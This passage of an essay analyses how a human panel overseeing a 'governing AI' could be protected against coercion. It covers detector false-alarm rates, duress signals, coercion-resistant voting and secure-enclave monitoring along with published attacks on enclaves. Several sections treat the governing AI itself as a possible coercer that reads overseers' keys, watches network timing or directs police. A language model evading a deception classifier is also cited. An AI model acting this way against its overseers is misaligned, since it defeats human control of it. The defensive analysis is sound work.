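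The National Research Council's hypothetical polygraph would do much worse. If set to catch 80% of spies, it would fail 16% of loyal employees, which for this panel would mean two or three false alarms every week. If set to flag fewer people, it would produce about 30 false alarms in ten years but miss four out of five weeks in which a panel member was coerced.

Rare events cause the same problem in insider-threat research. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) notes that even a low false-positive rate can overwhelm analysts with alerts, and that some common performance measures don't reveal this. An index like the one used for the polygraph doesn't change with the number of spies, so it can't show how many alarms will be correct.

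The figure of one coerced week in ten years is a guess, and nobody has data to replace it. If there were ten coerced weeks in that time, about 10% of alarms would be correct, and if there were none, every alarm would be false. The panel could not easily tell which of these situations it was in.

An alarm that is right 1% of the time still raises the estimated probability of coercion about ninetyfold. Seventy-eight false alarms are about one per overseer every two years, which might be tolerable if each led to nothing worse than a private conversation. Doctors accept similar odds in some screening programmes because they have a more accurate test for patients who screen positive. The National Research Council found no such second test for the polygraph, and nobody has one for coercion.

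### What would improve the odds

The result depends heavily on how long coercion lasts, how many signals the detector uses and when it checks. The table holds each signal's sensitivity at 90% and its false-alarm rate at 1%, and changes one condition at a time.

| Situation over ten years | Checks | True alarms expected | False alarms expected | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
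| Weekly checks, one coerced week | 7,800 | 0.9 | 78 | 1% |
| Weekly checks, one overseer coerced for six months | 7,800 | 23 | 78 | 23% |
| Two independent signals, both required | 7,800 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 51% |
| Two signals that often err together | 7,800 | 0.81 | 16 | 5% |
| Checks only before 40 votes, one overseer coerced once | 600 | 0.9 | 6 | 13% |

Prolonged coercion is easier to detect because the detector gets many chances. The detector could also wait for three weekly alarms in a row before reporting anything. If its errors were independent from week to week, the chance of a false run of three would be less than 1% over the whole decade. But innocent causes of stress, such as a divorce or an illness, also last. If they give an overseer with one false alarm an even chance of another the following week, the panel should expect about ten false runs in ten years. Waiting three weeks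 would also not help against a kidnapper who needs an overseer's vote tomorrow.

Combining signals has the same weakness. If payments and stress each gave false alarms in 1% of checks, for unrelated reasons, both would do so in only one check in 10,000, and an alarm from both would be slightly more likely to be right than wrong. With a third independent signal, an alarm from all three would be right about 99% of the time. In practice, a divorce can cause stress, lawyers' bills, new phone numbers and a second address at once. The fourth row of the table shows that most of the gain disappears if, when one signal gives a false alarm, the other does too one time in five.

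Requiring more evidence also means missing more victims. In Flynt's simulation, a rule that required two signals could never catch a careless employee who left traces in only one kind of record. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) analyses a similar choice with honeypots, decoys meant to attract malicious insiders. Requiring more suspicious events before accusing someone reduces false accusations if everything else stays fixed, but that advantage can vanish once the organisation adjusts its decoys and monitoring time to catch the same share of real culprits as before. Monitoring overseers for longer would also intrude more on their private lives.

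Checking only before votes looks like the most practical improvement. Four votes a year would require 600 checks over the decade, and the highest false-alarm rate that still gives even odds would rise from 1 in 8,700 to about 1 in 670. Overseers would also spend most of the year unmonitored. However, honest overseers sleep badly, take calls from strangers and change their minds in the days before a major vote, so the false-alarm rate would probably be higher than in an ordinary week. The schedule would also miss a coercer who stopped an overseer from calling a vote, and an emergency shutdown might leave no time for a check.

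Several alarms before the same vote would be stronger evidence than one. If errors were independent, three or more of the fifteen overseers would set off false alarms in about one vote in 2,400. But a frightening public event could set off false alarms for the whole panel. Requiring three alarms would also miss a threat to a single overseer, which could decide a close vote.

### Few examples, and coercers who adapt

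A machine-learning detector needs examples of coercion, and this panel would supply perhaps one in a decade. Even that one might be mislabeled as normal if the victim obeyed and kept quiet, which would train the detector to ignore the same signs next time.

The rarity of coercion also makes a good detector hard to verify. By a standard statistical rule, if a detector raises no false alarms in *N* checks, its false-alarm rate is below 3/*N* with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 8,700 would therefore take about 26,000 checks without a false alarm. The panel would need 33 years to complete that many. A thousand volunteers could do it in six months, but their lives would differ from the overseers', and detectors often fail when the setting changes.

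Tests with volunteers could give designers a fairly good estimate of the false alarm rate, but would tell them very little about how often the system detects real coercion. Measuring a 90% detection rate to within ten percentage points takes about 35 genuine cases, and researchers cannot ethically threaten people to create them. Volunteers could role-play being coerced, but they would know that nobody will hurt their children.

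Any measure of a detector's accuracy would also go out of date once coercers learned how the detector worked. The National Research Council warned that examinees can deliberately alter every response the polygraph records, and that serious adversaries have the most reason to learn how. Detectors that analyze writing can also be fooled. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a classifier confidently identified a set of lies, but caught only 9% of them after a language model reworded them.

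A victim may help hide the coercion, since a parent whose child is a hostage wants it to go undetected as much as the kidnapper does. The main exception is a victim who wants help and has a safe way to ask for it, because a deliberate signal does not require anyone to infer coercion from a heartbeat or a bank statement.

Having to evade detection makes coercion harder. A coercer who has to avoid telephones and bank transfers may need to meet the victim in person, which takes longer and risks witnesses. Tests of accuracy do not measure this benefit, which could be considerable against criminals or a foreign state but would be smaller against a fellow overseer, who already meets the victim at work.

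Keeping the detector's design secret would slow adaptation to it, but secrecy conflicts with output verification, because overseers cannot check that the agreed program is running if they are not allowed to know its design. A governing AI that helped write or maintain the software would know the design anyway.

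## Could overseers signal coercion themselves, or make it pointless?

A detector has to infer coercion from indirect signs, but the victim already knows about it. This allows two approaches that don't require monitoring anyone's private life. Overseers could have a way to call for help without the coercer noticing. The voting system could also let them secretly disobey the coercer, which would remove much of the reason to threaten them.

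### Panic passwords

The simplest duress signal is a second password that an overseer uses only under threat. Both passwords appear to unlock the account, but the second also alerts somebody. Some burglar alarms work the same way. If an intruder orders a householder to switch off the alarm, the householder can type a code that silences it and calls for help.

A coercer probably knows that such codes exist. If every overseer has exactly two passwords, the coercer can demand both and pick one, with an even chance of avoiding the alarm. Jeremy Clark and Urs Hengartner's *Panic Passwords* (2008) describes a way around this. The real password is five words from a dictionary, any other five words from it raise the alarm, and a misspelled word produces an ordinary error message. The coercer can't collect every panic password, and most typing mistakes don't raise the alarm.

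A government can also order someone not to use a panic password. In the Massachusetts case *Commonwealth v. Gelfgatt*, a court ordered a defendant to unlock his storage devices and forbade him to enter a "fake" password. *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (Cohen, Scheffler and Varia, 2022) argues that a court should be able to forbid this only if the government can check which password the defendant used. The argument rests on an interpretation of the US constitutional right against self-incrimination, on which courts disagree. But a kidnapper who says "no tricks" has the same practical problem, because the order does little if the kidnapper can't tell whether the victim obeyed it.

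The alert still has to travel from the account to whoever responds, and a coercer who controls the network might see it leave.

### Ask for Alice

In *Ask for Alice*, Imanda and Rasmussen (2023) designed a signal for this harder case. The title echoes Ask for Angela, a British campaign in which people who feel unsafe in a bar can ask the staff for "Angela". They assume a coercer who can watch the victim's screen, control the network and read the contents of encrypted web sessions.

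1. Websites volunteer to relay signals. Each gives a trusted coordinator a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to that site, and agrees on a secret key with the coordinator.
2. The user enrols while the coercer is absent. The user and the coordinator agree on a secret key and a counter, and the coordinator issues an identifier. The user chooses some of the websites and says what should happen after a signal.
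3. To signal, the user does something unobtrusive, such as pressing a keyboard shortcut, and then opens one of those websites. Every secure web connection starts with the browser sending a 256-bit random number. The user's software replaces this number with an encrypted message containing a marker, the identifier and an authentication code computed from the secret key and the counter.
4. The website decrypts the opening number of every connection. An ordinary visitor's number turns into gibberish, which the website ignores. If the marker appears, the website passes the identifier and the code to the coordinator.
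5. The coordinator checks the code and sends a confirmation back through the website, perhaps disguised as an advertisement on the page.

The authentication code stops a dishonest website from inventing signals, and the counter stops it from resending old ones. With a 32-bit marker, an ordinary random number looks like a signal about once in 4.3 billion connections, and the coordinator's checks would reject practically all of those. Chance false alarms would be far rarer than 1 in 8,700, the highest rate acceptable for a weekly detector. But nobody has measured how often frightened people would forget the shortcut or calm people would press it by accident, and Imanda and Rasmussen leave its design to future work.

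Imanda and Rasmussen define "without the coercer noticing" with a game. A challenger tosses a coin and generates *n* opening numbers. If the coin lands heads, all of them are ordinary, and if it lands tails, one hides a distress message. The adversary sees the numbers and the website's public key, then guesses how the coin landed. The adversary's advantage is the difference between how often they guess tails when the coin landed tails and how often they guess tails when it landed heads. The signal is secure if no adversary with realistic computing power has more than a negligible advantage.

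The published design doesn't meet that standard. Its distress messages always pass a simple mathematical test that checks whether both halves encode points on a particular curve, whereas a random number passes only one time in four. Imanda and Rasmussen calculate that the test hardly helps the coercer, but their calculation covers just one of the roughly 2^254 values that a distress message can take. Adding up all of them gives an advantage of 0.75 when *n* is 1 and about 0.7/√*n* when *n* is large. A coercer who has recorded a thousand connections gains about 2%, which is tolerable. One who stands behind an overseer during a single login gains far more, because a number that fails the test rules out a signal and one that passes makes the odds of a signal four times what they were.

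Fitting the message into 256 bits also requires a curve about half the standard size. Breaking a key of that size takes roughly 2^63 steps, which a state could manage.

A small panel could avoid both flaws. Imanda and Rasmussen chose public-key encryption because it scales to very large numbers of users. With only fifteen overseers, each could share a separate secret key with each website, and standard secret-key ciphers produce output that looks entirely random. The website would have to try fifteen keys on each connection, which takes little computation.

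The scheme's assumptions would mostly be harder to satisfy for overseers of a governing AI. Imanda and Rasmussen assume that the coercer is absent during enrolment, that the coordinator is always honest and that the keys on the user's device stay secret. They also exclude attacks that analyse the timing of traffic. Enrolment is easier for overseers than for victims of domestic abuse, who may already live with the coercer, because the panel could enrol every new member on the day of appointment. But if the governing AI maintains the overseers' phones, it can probably read the keys. If it also runs the telephone network, it might see an overseer open a news site and, a moment later, the site contact the coordinator. Real signals would be so rare that seeing this once could be enough to identify the overseer who sent one. The websites could hide real signals by sending the coordinator identical-looking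 messages every minute, whether or not anyone had signalled.

The panel could not treat silence as evidence that nobody was under threat. A victim may be too frightened to signal, especially if a visible response could put a hostage in danger.

### Votes nobody can prove

Coercion-resistant voting addresses a different weakness, which is that voters may be able to prove to a coercer how they voted. A coercer usually wants that proof, and the secret ballot makes it difficult to get. Online voting can make it easy again. Many systems publish every encrypted ballot so that voters can confirm theirs were counted, and a voter who keeps the data used to encrypt a ballot can show anyone what it contains.

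In 1994, Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra proposed a remedy called receipt-freeness, which means that voters cannot prove how they voted even if they want to. This is not enough against a coercer who gives orders during the vote. *TRIP* (Merino, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) lists three attacks that can defeat systems with only this protection. The coercer can make the victim cast an invalid vote, make the victim abstain, or take the victim's login details and vote in their place. Forced abstention would be especially useful against the panel, because a correction needs ten yes votes, so an absent overseer counts as a no.

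In 2005 Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson defined a stronger property, coercion resistance, which also covers these attacks. The coercer must be unable to tell whether the victim obeyed, even if the victim is willing to cooperate. In their scheme, each voter privately receives a real credential, which works like a password for voting, and can make any number of fake ones that look the same. A voter under threat hands over a fake credential or votes with it as ordered, then later uses the real one in private. Before the count, the election's trustees remove the ballots cast with fake credentials without revealing whose they were.

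Merino and colleagues note that a coercer who is deceived into believing they have someone's only credential is less likely to make further demands.

Cortier, Gaudry and Yang (2022) show in *Is the JCJ voting system really coercion-resistant?* that that removal step leaks more information than it needs to, and that earlier analysts missed this partly because the formal definition of coercion resistance was too weak. They propose a corrected system, CHide. The leak would matter more on a small panel. If sixteen ballots arrive from fifteen overseers and the trustees discard one, a coercer who knows those numbers has good reason to suspect that the victim cheated. As a precaution, the trustees could add decoy ballots to every vote.

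Estonia uses a simpler method in its national elections. Voters can vote online as often as they like, and only the last vote counts, so a victim can obey and then quietly vote again. A coercer can defeat this by forcing the vote just before the deadline or by keeping the victim's identity card until voting closes.

Loki, a system proposed in 2024, was meant to protect voters against last-minute coercion without giving them a credential to hide. A server adds decoy ballots to each voter's public record, and the voter remembers which ballots they cast freely and includes a hidden list of them with each new ballot. A victim gives the coercer a wrong list, so the server ignores the coercer's ballot. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias, 2026) shows that a coercer can try every plausible list, because most people vote only once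 and their records are short. With voting habits like those in Estonia's 2021 local elections, a coercer with time to cast three ballots would succeed at least 80% of the time.

They also proved that, for a large class of systems, including all the well-known ones, a voter whose only private moment might come before the coercion cannot be protected unless the voter and the authorities already share a secret. Without one, the authorities cannot distinguish the voter from a coercer who has taken over everything the voter has. Ask for Alice has the same requirement, so the panel would have to prepare its members before anyone threatened them, whichever approach it chose.

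### The Boston study

Fake credentials only help people who can use them. Merino, Azhir and colleagues (2024), in *E-Vote Your Conscience*, recruited 150 people in a suburban park in Boston, Massachusetts, to register and vote in a mock election. Participants used a kiosk that printed credentials on paper. For a real credential, it printed one code, asked the participant to choose and scan an envelope, and then printed the rest. For a fake one, the participant scanned the envelope first and the kiosk printed everything at once. The finished papers looked alike, so only someone who had watched the printing knew which was real. (A zero-knowledge proof built into the real credential lets voters check that it is genuine.)

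The researchers showed fake credentials to 120 of the participants. Of those participants, 96% understood what the credentials were for, and 53% said they would create them in a real election. During the study, 92 people made at least one. When asked to vote with their real credential, nine of the 92, about 10%, used a fake one by mistake. One of the nine had thrown the real credential away. The researchers couldn't explain the other eight errors, but they suggest that some participants may have regarded the person running the study as a coercer, in which case using a fake credential would have been the correct response.

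An error rate of 10% would be serious on a panel. If all fifteen overseers held fake credentials and made this mistake at the same rate, at least one real vote would go uncounted in about 79% of decisions. Nobody would notice, because the system has to make a fake vote look exactly like a real one. Overseers would get more practice than people who stopped in a park for half an hour, so their error rate should be lower. But nobody in Boston was under threat, and fear might raise the rate.

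The researchers also rigged the kiosk for some participants so that it issued only fake credentials. Among those given no warning, 10% reported the problem on the spot, compared with 47% of those who had seen a video warning about it. Suppose someone tampered with the panel's kiosk to steal six votes, enough to block any correction. If overseers reported the problem at these rates, independently of one another, the theft would go unreported 53% of the time without the warning and about 2% of the time with it.

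The system also has a feature for voters who cannot safely hide a real credential, though the Boston study did not test it. Merino (2025) explains in *Votegral* that they can hand their vote to a political party during registration and leave with only fake credentials. The published results show how many people did this without naming them, which Merino calls "coercion evidence".

From that count, the panel would learn that somebody felt threatened and very little else. It would still be better evidence than the number of fake credentials, because people in Boston wanted those for many reasons, including as "a fun souvenir", and nobody would give up control of a vote for a reason like that. But the panel would need someone, perhaps a deputy, to receive the vote as a political party would, and a coercer could threaten that person next. Also, if the count went from zero to one, a coercer with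 a single victim would know who was responsible.

### What a count of fifteen gives away

Even a perfect voting system has to announce a result, and on a panel of fifteen the total can reveal how someone voted in a way that a national election's total would not. Suppose a coercer orders one overseer to vote no and already knows that nine of the others will vote yes and five will vote no. A result of 10 to 5 proves that the victim disobeyed. If the coercer has instead threatened six overseers to make them block a correction, ten yes votes prove that at least one of the six disobeyed, because the other nine can cast only nine votes. The coercer may not know which one and could punish all six.

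How much the coercer learns from the result depends on how well they can predict the other votes. The table measures this as the chance of catching a disobedient overseer minus the chance of wrongly accusing an obedient one, assuming the coercer guesses as well as possible. A score of 0 means the coercer learns nothing from the result, and 1 means they know for certain whether the overseer obeyed.

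| What the coercer knows about the other fourteen overseers | Panel publishes the exact count | Panel publishes only "passed" or "failed" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: each seems equally likely to vote yes or no | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Eight will vote yes, four no, and two could go either way | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Exactly nine will vote yes | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly eight will vote yes | 1 | 0 |

With a million voters and no knowledge of how they will vote, the score for an exact count would be about 0.0008. The panel's best case is more than 250 times worse. Publishing only the outcome helps in some situations, but not in the close votes a coercer would care about most. Overseers also debate before they vote, so most of them, including any coercer among them, will know roughly where their colleagues stand. A victim might have to speak against a motion in the debate and then secretly vote for it.

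A panel that meets in person could get most of this protection from paper ballots, a booth and a ban on telephones. That would also keep the governing AI away from the count. Paper doesn't stop a coercer from making an overseer stay home and abstain, though, because everyone can see who attended. With fake credentials, an overseer who seemed to be abstaining could still vote online.

### Secret or recorded votes

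Protecting overseers in this way means the public can't see how they vote. If an overseer repeatedly blocked sensible corrections, citizens would have no voting record to judge them by, and journalists couldn't compare their votes with their financial interests. Overseers could explain their votes, but nobody could check the explanations, because a system that stops a victim from proving a vote to a coercer also stops an honest overseer from proving one to the public.

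Public institutions resolve this conflict in different ways. The Bank of England publishes how each member of its interest-rate committee voted, while the European Central Bank does not, partly to protect the heads of national central banks from pressure at home. Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argue in *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017) that an international court can have at most two of three things: independent judges, judges who answer to the governments that appoint them, and published individual votes. They are concerned about judges who want another term, a problem that a single long term would solve, but this would not help an overseer whose family is in danger.

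The case for secret votes is stronger for this panel than for a legislature. Voters choose legislators to represent them and need to know whether they did. Overseers have a narrower task, and the public can still hold the panel as a whole responsible for its decisions. Recorded votes can lead members to vote out of fear, as Romney's unnamed colleague reportedly did when he voted against impeachment because he feared for his family. The panel could publish its reasons without names and seal the individual votes for several decades. A kidnapper would no longer be holding the hostage by then, but a blackmailer's secret might still be damaging.

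### A hostage, a secret and a bribe

Suppose kidnappers take an overseer's daughter and demand a no vote. A duress signal suits this case because the overseer wants help but can't ask for it openly. The Northern Bank officials might have used one during the robbery, or they might have decided that the risk to their families was too great. A signal at least leaves that choice to the victim.

Coercion-resistant voting protects the overseer less here, because the kidnappers don't need to know how any individual voted. They can threaten to kill the girl if the correction passes, so even a secret yes vote endangers her. If the other fourteen votes were all toss-ups, that vote would make the correction 12 percentage points more likely to pass, and few parents would accept that risk.

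Someone blackmailed over a secret wants as few people as possible to know it. Even a signal that carries only an identifier may seem too dangerous, because whoever receives it will start asking questions. The secret may then spread, as Joseph Alsop's did after he reported the KGB's attempt to blackmail him. A secret vote lets the victim defy the blackmailer without telling anyone. This protection is weaker if the vote is close, or if the blackmailer threatens to publish the secret whenever the motion passes. A secret vote also leaves the blackmailer free to try again, and the rest of the panel never learns that one of its members is under threat.

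An overseer who welcomes a bribe won't send a duress signal. Coercion resistance can still help, because it aims to prevent even willing people from proving that they obeyed. A briber who can't check what the money bought may decide not to pay, and an overseer could take the money and vote the other way. Some people in Boston immediately saw this possibility and said they might sell their fake credentials. But a briber can pay by results, and has no need to check an overseer who already agrees. Secure enclaves could also let a willing seller hand over a vote in a way the buyer can verify.

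## What could secure enclaves contribute?

A duress signal doesn't help an overseer who is too frightened to send it, so the panel might still want a program that reads the overseers' records and raises an alarm. Running the program in a secure enclave is meant to hide those records from whoever operates the computer. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes this as separating roles, so that one party runs the chip, another secures it, and a third controls the data.

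Current designs work in roughly the same way, which Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, sets out:

1. **Isolation.** The processor reserves part of the memory and blocks all other software from it. That includes the operating system and the hypervisor, the program that lets one server host many customers' virtual machines.
2. **Memory encryption.** The processor encrypts whatever it writes to this region and decrypts it on the way back, so the memory modules hold only scrambled data.
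3. **Measurement.** When the program starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of it, which changes if anyone alters the code.
4. **Attestation.** The hardware signs a report containing the fingerprint and the version of the chip's own built-in software (its firmware). The signing key comes from a secret inside the chip, and the chipmaker certifies it, so the recipient can trace the signature back to the chipmaker's root key.
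5. **Release.** The data owner's device compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects. Only if they match does it send the data, over an encrypted connection that should end inside the enclave.

Intel's older design, SGX, protects a single program, while its newer one, TDX, and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel is dropping SGX in favour of TDX. This is inconvenient for a small monitor, because anyone checking the software that the fingerprint identifies may have to inspect an operating system as well.

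### One overseer's week

Suppose overseer 7's phone holds the fingerprint of a monitoring program that the panel has approved. Every Sunday the phone sends the enclave a random number and requests a signed report that includes it, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. If the report is valid and matches the fingerprint, the phone encrypts the week's messages, calls and payments with a key it shares only with the enclave. The program, which might contain an AI model, reads them and returns either "no concern" or "check on this person". It encrypts the result, pads it to a fixed length and sends it at nine on Monday morning, so that neither the size nor the timing reveals the result. Then it erases the records and the key. The operator may have copied the encrypted traffic, but can't read it without the key.

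In the terms of structured transparency, this provides input privacy and output verification, but it does not establish that the input is complete. A coercer who controls the phone can delete the threatening message before Sunday, and the enclave will examine only what is left.

The operator can also run the program again. If they could resubmit the same records without Tuesday's and see the alarm disappear, they would learn that the alarm depended on Tuesday's records. The program therefore has to refuse records it has already processed, which requires storing information about earlier weeks. A detector that waits for three alarms in a row also needs stored information. But enclaves usually keep long-term data encrypted on an ordinary disk, where the operator can replace this week's data with last month's. Preventing that requires a counter the operator can't reset, which the overseers'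 phones could keep.

The operator can also shut the enclave down. An enclave can hide data from its operator but can't make the operator deliver an alarm, so the program should send a signed and dated message every week, even when there is no concern. A missing message would then be a reason to check on the overseer in person.

### Attacks on the memory bus

In 2025 researchers showed that someone with access to the hardware could defeat both the encryption and the attestation. The most serious of these attacks is *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), named after "trusted execution environment", another term for an enclave. It uses an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and a memory module and records the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with mostly second-hand equipment,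 and it worked on DDR5, the memory in current servers.

Server chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. Someone who sees enough repetitions can work out which data each result represents, even though the device can't decrypt anything. Chuang and colleagues used this method to recover an attestation key from Intel machines that were fully updated and had the highest trust status. They could then sign a report for any program, even one running on a computer with no protection. Overseer 7's phone would accept the signature as genuine and send a week of private messages to the attacker.

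They also passed the attestation check for Nvidia's confidential computing, which protects work on graphics processors, by presenting another computer's report as their own. This matters if the monitor contains a large AI model, which would probably run on graphics processors. They extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's chips.

Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had done similar damage on systems with older DDR4 memory. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. That position is defensible for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and trusts its guards, but it is much less reassuring for a panel that wants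 protection from whoever controls the building. When the TEE.fail attack was published, The Hacker News (2025) reported no known use of it outside research.

According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption engine in existing chips by updating their microcode, the processor's lowest level of software. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers used stronger encryption but supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, compared with a terabyte on servers. That is easily enough for fifteen people's text messages, but not for a capable language model. Sakurai also notes that Intel has discontinued those chips.

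The attacks became cheaper in 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a $159 device that someone can install in minutes. It makes the memory module discard new data, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. Encrypting the memory doesn't prevent this because the encryption doesn't show whether data is current. After one visit to the machine, an attacker who controls its software can do the rest remotely. On Intel's TDX, the researchers copied a protected machine's memory and then restored the original state, leaving its attestation unchanged. They also made a virtual machine with a back door pass as a trusted one. Intel's optional stronger protection prevents the first attack but not the second.

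### Attacks by software alone

Software attacks are the greater worry because a governing AI might well run the data centre, whereas it would need a human accomplice to install a device. Several software attacks against AMD appeared in 2026. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, which gave a malicious host full access to protected memory with a 100% success rate. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers two more from November.

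| Attack | What the attacker needs | What researchers did | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Control of the host's software | Read and changed protected memory, forged reports | A fix |
| Mior | Control of the hypervisor and start-up software, plus a device such as a graphics card | Read and changed protected memory in all 1,000 attempts, forged reports | Firmware dated August; update for server makers planned for December |
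| Skyfall | Control of the hypervisor | Recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine | Microcode dated August; update for server makers planned for November |
| BadFuse | Ability to replace the chip's firmware with an old version | Extracted the secret behind a chip's signing keys | No action considered necessary |

Mior interfered with start-up, when a security processor fills in a table that records the owner of each part of memory. The researchers diverted some of these entries to a graphics card they controlled, so start-up appeared to succeed while part of the real table stayed blank. They tested only one processor model.

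BadFuse is harder to repair because it starts from a flaw in code that AMD cannot rewrite after manufacture. AMD's chips derive a different signing key for each firmware version, so that someone who breaks an old version can't pretend to be running a new one. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the secret from which a chip derives all of these keys. They did so on Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. AMD replied that the attack depended on a previously disclosed vulnerability. The panel's practical remedy would be to refuse reports from Milan chips.

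These are laboratory results on particular chips, and AMD has issued or scheduled fixes for three of the four. But updates take months to arrive, and the host usually installs them. If the host is also the suspect, the overseers' phones should reject any report that shows outdated firmware.

The way devices connect to enclaves also has a weakness. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar found that an attacker could silently redirect a connection intended for one enclave to another machine. The team tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented a related attack in which the client checks a genuine server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, was among the affected systems. Sakurai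 argues that redirection to another sound enclave running the same program is harmless, so the danger comes from machines that an attacker can physically reach.

### A guarded room

Attestation identifies the program and the chip but, as *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out, gives no details of the environment the machine runs in. An attacker could buy a similar server, extract its key at home and use that key to impersonate the panel's enclave, even if the real machine were guarded.

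Sakurai's remedy uses the unique identifier in each processor. An organisation signs a list of the processors in its care, and a user's device accepts only those. A key stolen from any other chip fails, because the chipmaker's certificate ties it to the chip it came from. The extra check took about five milliseconds in tests on Intel's enclaves. Intel has a version for its own chips, and AMD offers something similar to cloud companies. The Proof of Cloud Alliance goes further: several organisations physically witness where a machine is and vote on whether to add it to a register. Sakurai considers this expensive, which is fair for a company with thousands of servers, but a panel with two servers could afford it and would avoid relying on one organisation's word.

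The room still needs guards, whom an attacker could bribe or threaten. Sakurai's design leaves that to the organisation. De Meulemeester and colleagues list some ways an attacker might get to a server: as a technician, by tampering with it during delivery, or through legal compulsion. If the government's AI directs the police, legal compulsion could be the easiest.

Tamper detection would help with the technician. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in hardware modules that erase the keys if someone opens the case, and the panel could enclose its whole server in the same way. But a coercer who only wants to disable the monitor could set off the sensor on purpose. A sensor also can't detect a device installed before the case was sealed. To guard against this, the panel could buy ten identical servers, pick one at random to use and take the other nine apart. Someone who had tampered with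 one server would escape detection only if the panel picked it, a 10% chance, and someone who had tampered with two or more would always be found out. This works for an extra circuit board, which an inspector can see, but not for a flaw inside the processor.

Running the same program on chips from two manufacturers would make alarms harder to forge but leaks more likely. Suppose each chip has an independent 10% chance of being broken over ten years. If an alarm counts only when both chips agree, the chance that an attacker can forge one falls to 1%. But both machines hold the overseers' records, so the chance of a leak rises to 19%. To make leaks less likely too, the panel would have to divide the records so that neither machine could read them alone, which requires secure multiparty computation. In practice, the failures wouldn't be independent, because TEE.fail and DDRop each affect both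 Intel and AMD.

With only fifteen overseers, a simpler precaution would be for them to bring their phones to the guarded room before each vote and connect them to the server by cable. An attacker would then gain nothing by forging a report from a machine elsewhere or redirecting the connection. The overseers would still have to trust that nobody had compromised the server in front of them.

### Trusting the chipmaker

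None of these measures removes the need to trust the chipmaker. Sakurai notes that the chipmaker knows either the signing key or the secret behind it, so it could sign a false report that appears to come from the panel's processor. Intel also supplies the certificates, the lists of revoked machines and the security information that attestation services use. An error or a malicious entry in any of these could shut the monitor down.

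The 2022 paper *Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted Execution Environments* considers it fairly safe to assume that manufacturers won't attack all their customers, but adds that the risk from them can't be ignored. A mass attack would probably be discovered and would ruin the company, but a single false report sent to one overseer's phone might never be noticed. Intel and AMD are American companies, so a panel in another country would also have to consider what the US government could order them to do.

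New hardware may require the panel to trust more companies. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes memory modules that authenticate themselves to the processor, which should make interposers harder to use. Somebody must certify those modules, and the paper suggests either the memory manufacturer or a third party.

### Enclaves in a coercer's hands

Coercers and vote-buyers have a use for attestation too, because coercion-resistant voting works by denying them proof.

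The research on this comes from decentralized autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups whose members usually vote with cryptocurrency tokens. *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023) describes a "dark DAO", a vote-buying scheme that uses an enclave to conceal who takes part. It relies on key encumbrance, in which the enclave creates the secret key that signs a member's votes and never shows it to the member, who can use it only as the program allows. The program might permit ordinary payments but sign votes only as the buyer directs. The buyer checks the attestation before paying, and the member can't cheat by voting again because they have no copy of the key.

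Kelkar, Babel and colleagues explain in *Complete Knowledge* that enclaves undermine many designs because most cryptographic protocols assume that people who can use a secret also know it. An enclave can let someone use a secret without knowing it. In *Liquefaction*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) built a working wallet platform on the same principle. Ari Juels, who helped to define coercion resistance in 2005, co-wrote both papers.

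Letting the panel's overseers replace an earlier vote would not protect them if an enclave held the voting key and signed only once. Fake credentials should work better if overseers collect them on paper from a kiosk, because an enclave that receives one later can't verify whether it is real. If the panel issued credentials online, a coercer could insist that overseers register through an enclave, which would capture the real credential.

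The attackers who would gain most from secure enclaves are coercers who want to stay distant and anonymous, such as a foreign state or the governing AI, and bribers dealing with sellers who don't trust them. A kidnapper standing beside the victim would gain little. A coercer who arrives halfway through an overseer's term also faces the risk that the overseer has already seen the key and kept a copy.

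*DAO Decentralization* (2023) published code for a dark DAO, arguing that the short-term threat was limited because dark DAOs work well only where voting power is widely spread, and in existing DAOs it is concentrated. That argument doesn't apply to fifteen overseers with one vote each.

The proposed defence is a proof of complete knowledge, which shows that someone has unrestricted use of a key. Kelkar and colleagues built two versions of a prototype, one using enclaves and the other using Bitcoin-mining chips. Both work because encumbrance ends once the key leaks. *DAO Decentralization* explains that a valid proof shows an eavesdropper has seen the whole key or could have seen it, so a wallet that produced one would destroy the guarantee it had sold. The panel could demand such a proof before registering an overseer's key.

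The enclave version of the proof depends on attestation, so a forged report of the kind TEE.fail made possible could defeat it. An overseer with expert help might also send the coercer a forged report of obedience. But a coercer can insist on an enclave in their own custody, guarded as carefully as the panel's. Paper ballots avoid the problem because they use no key that an enclave could hold.

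## What could zero-knowledge proofs show?

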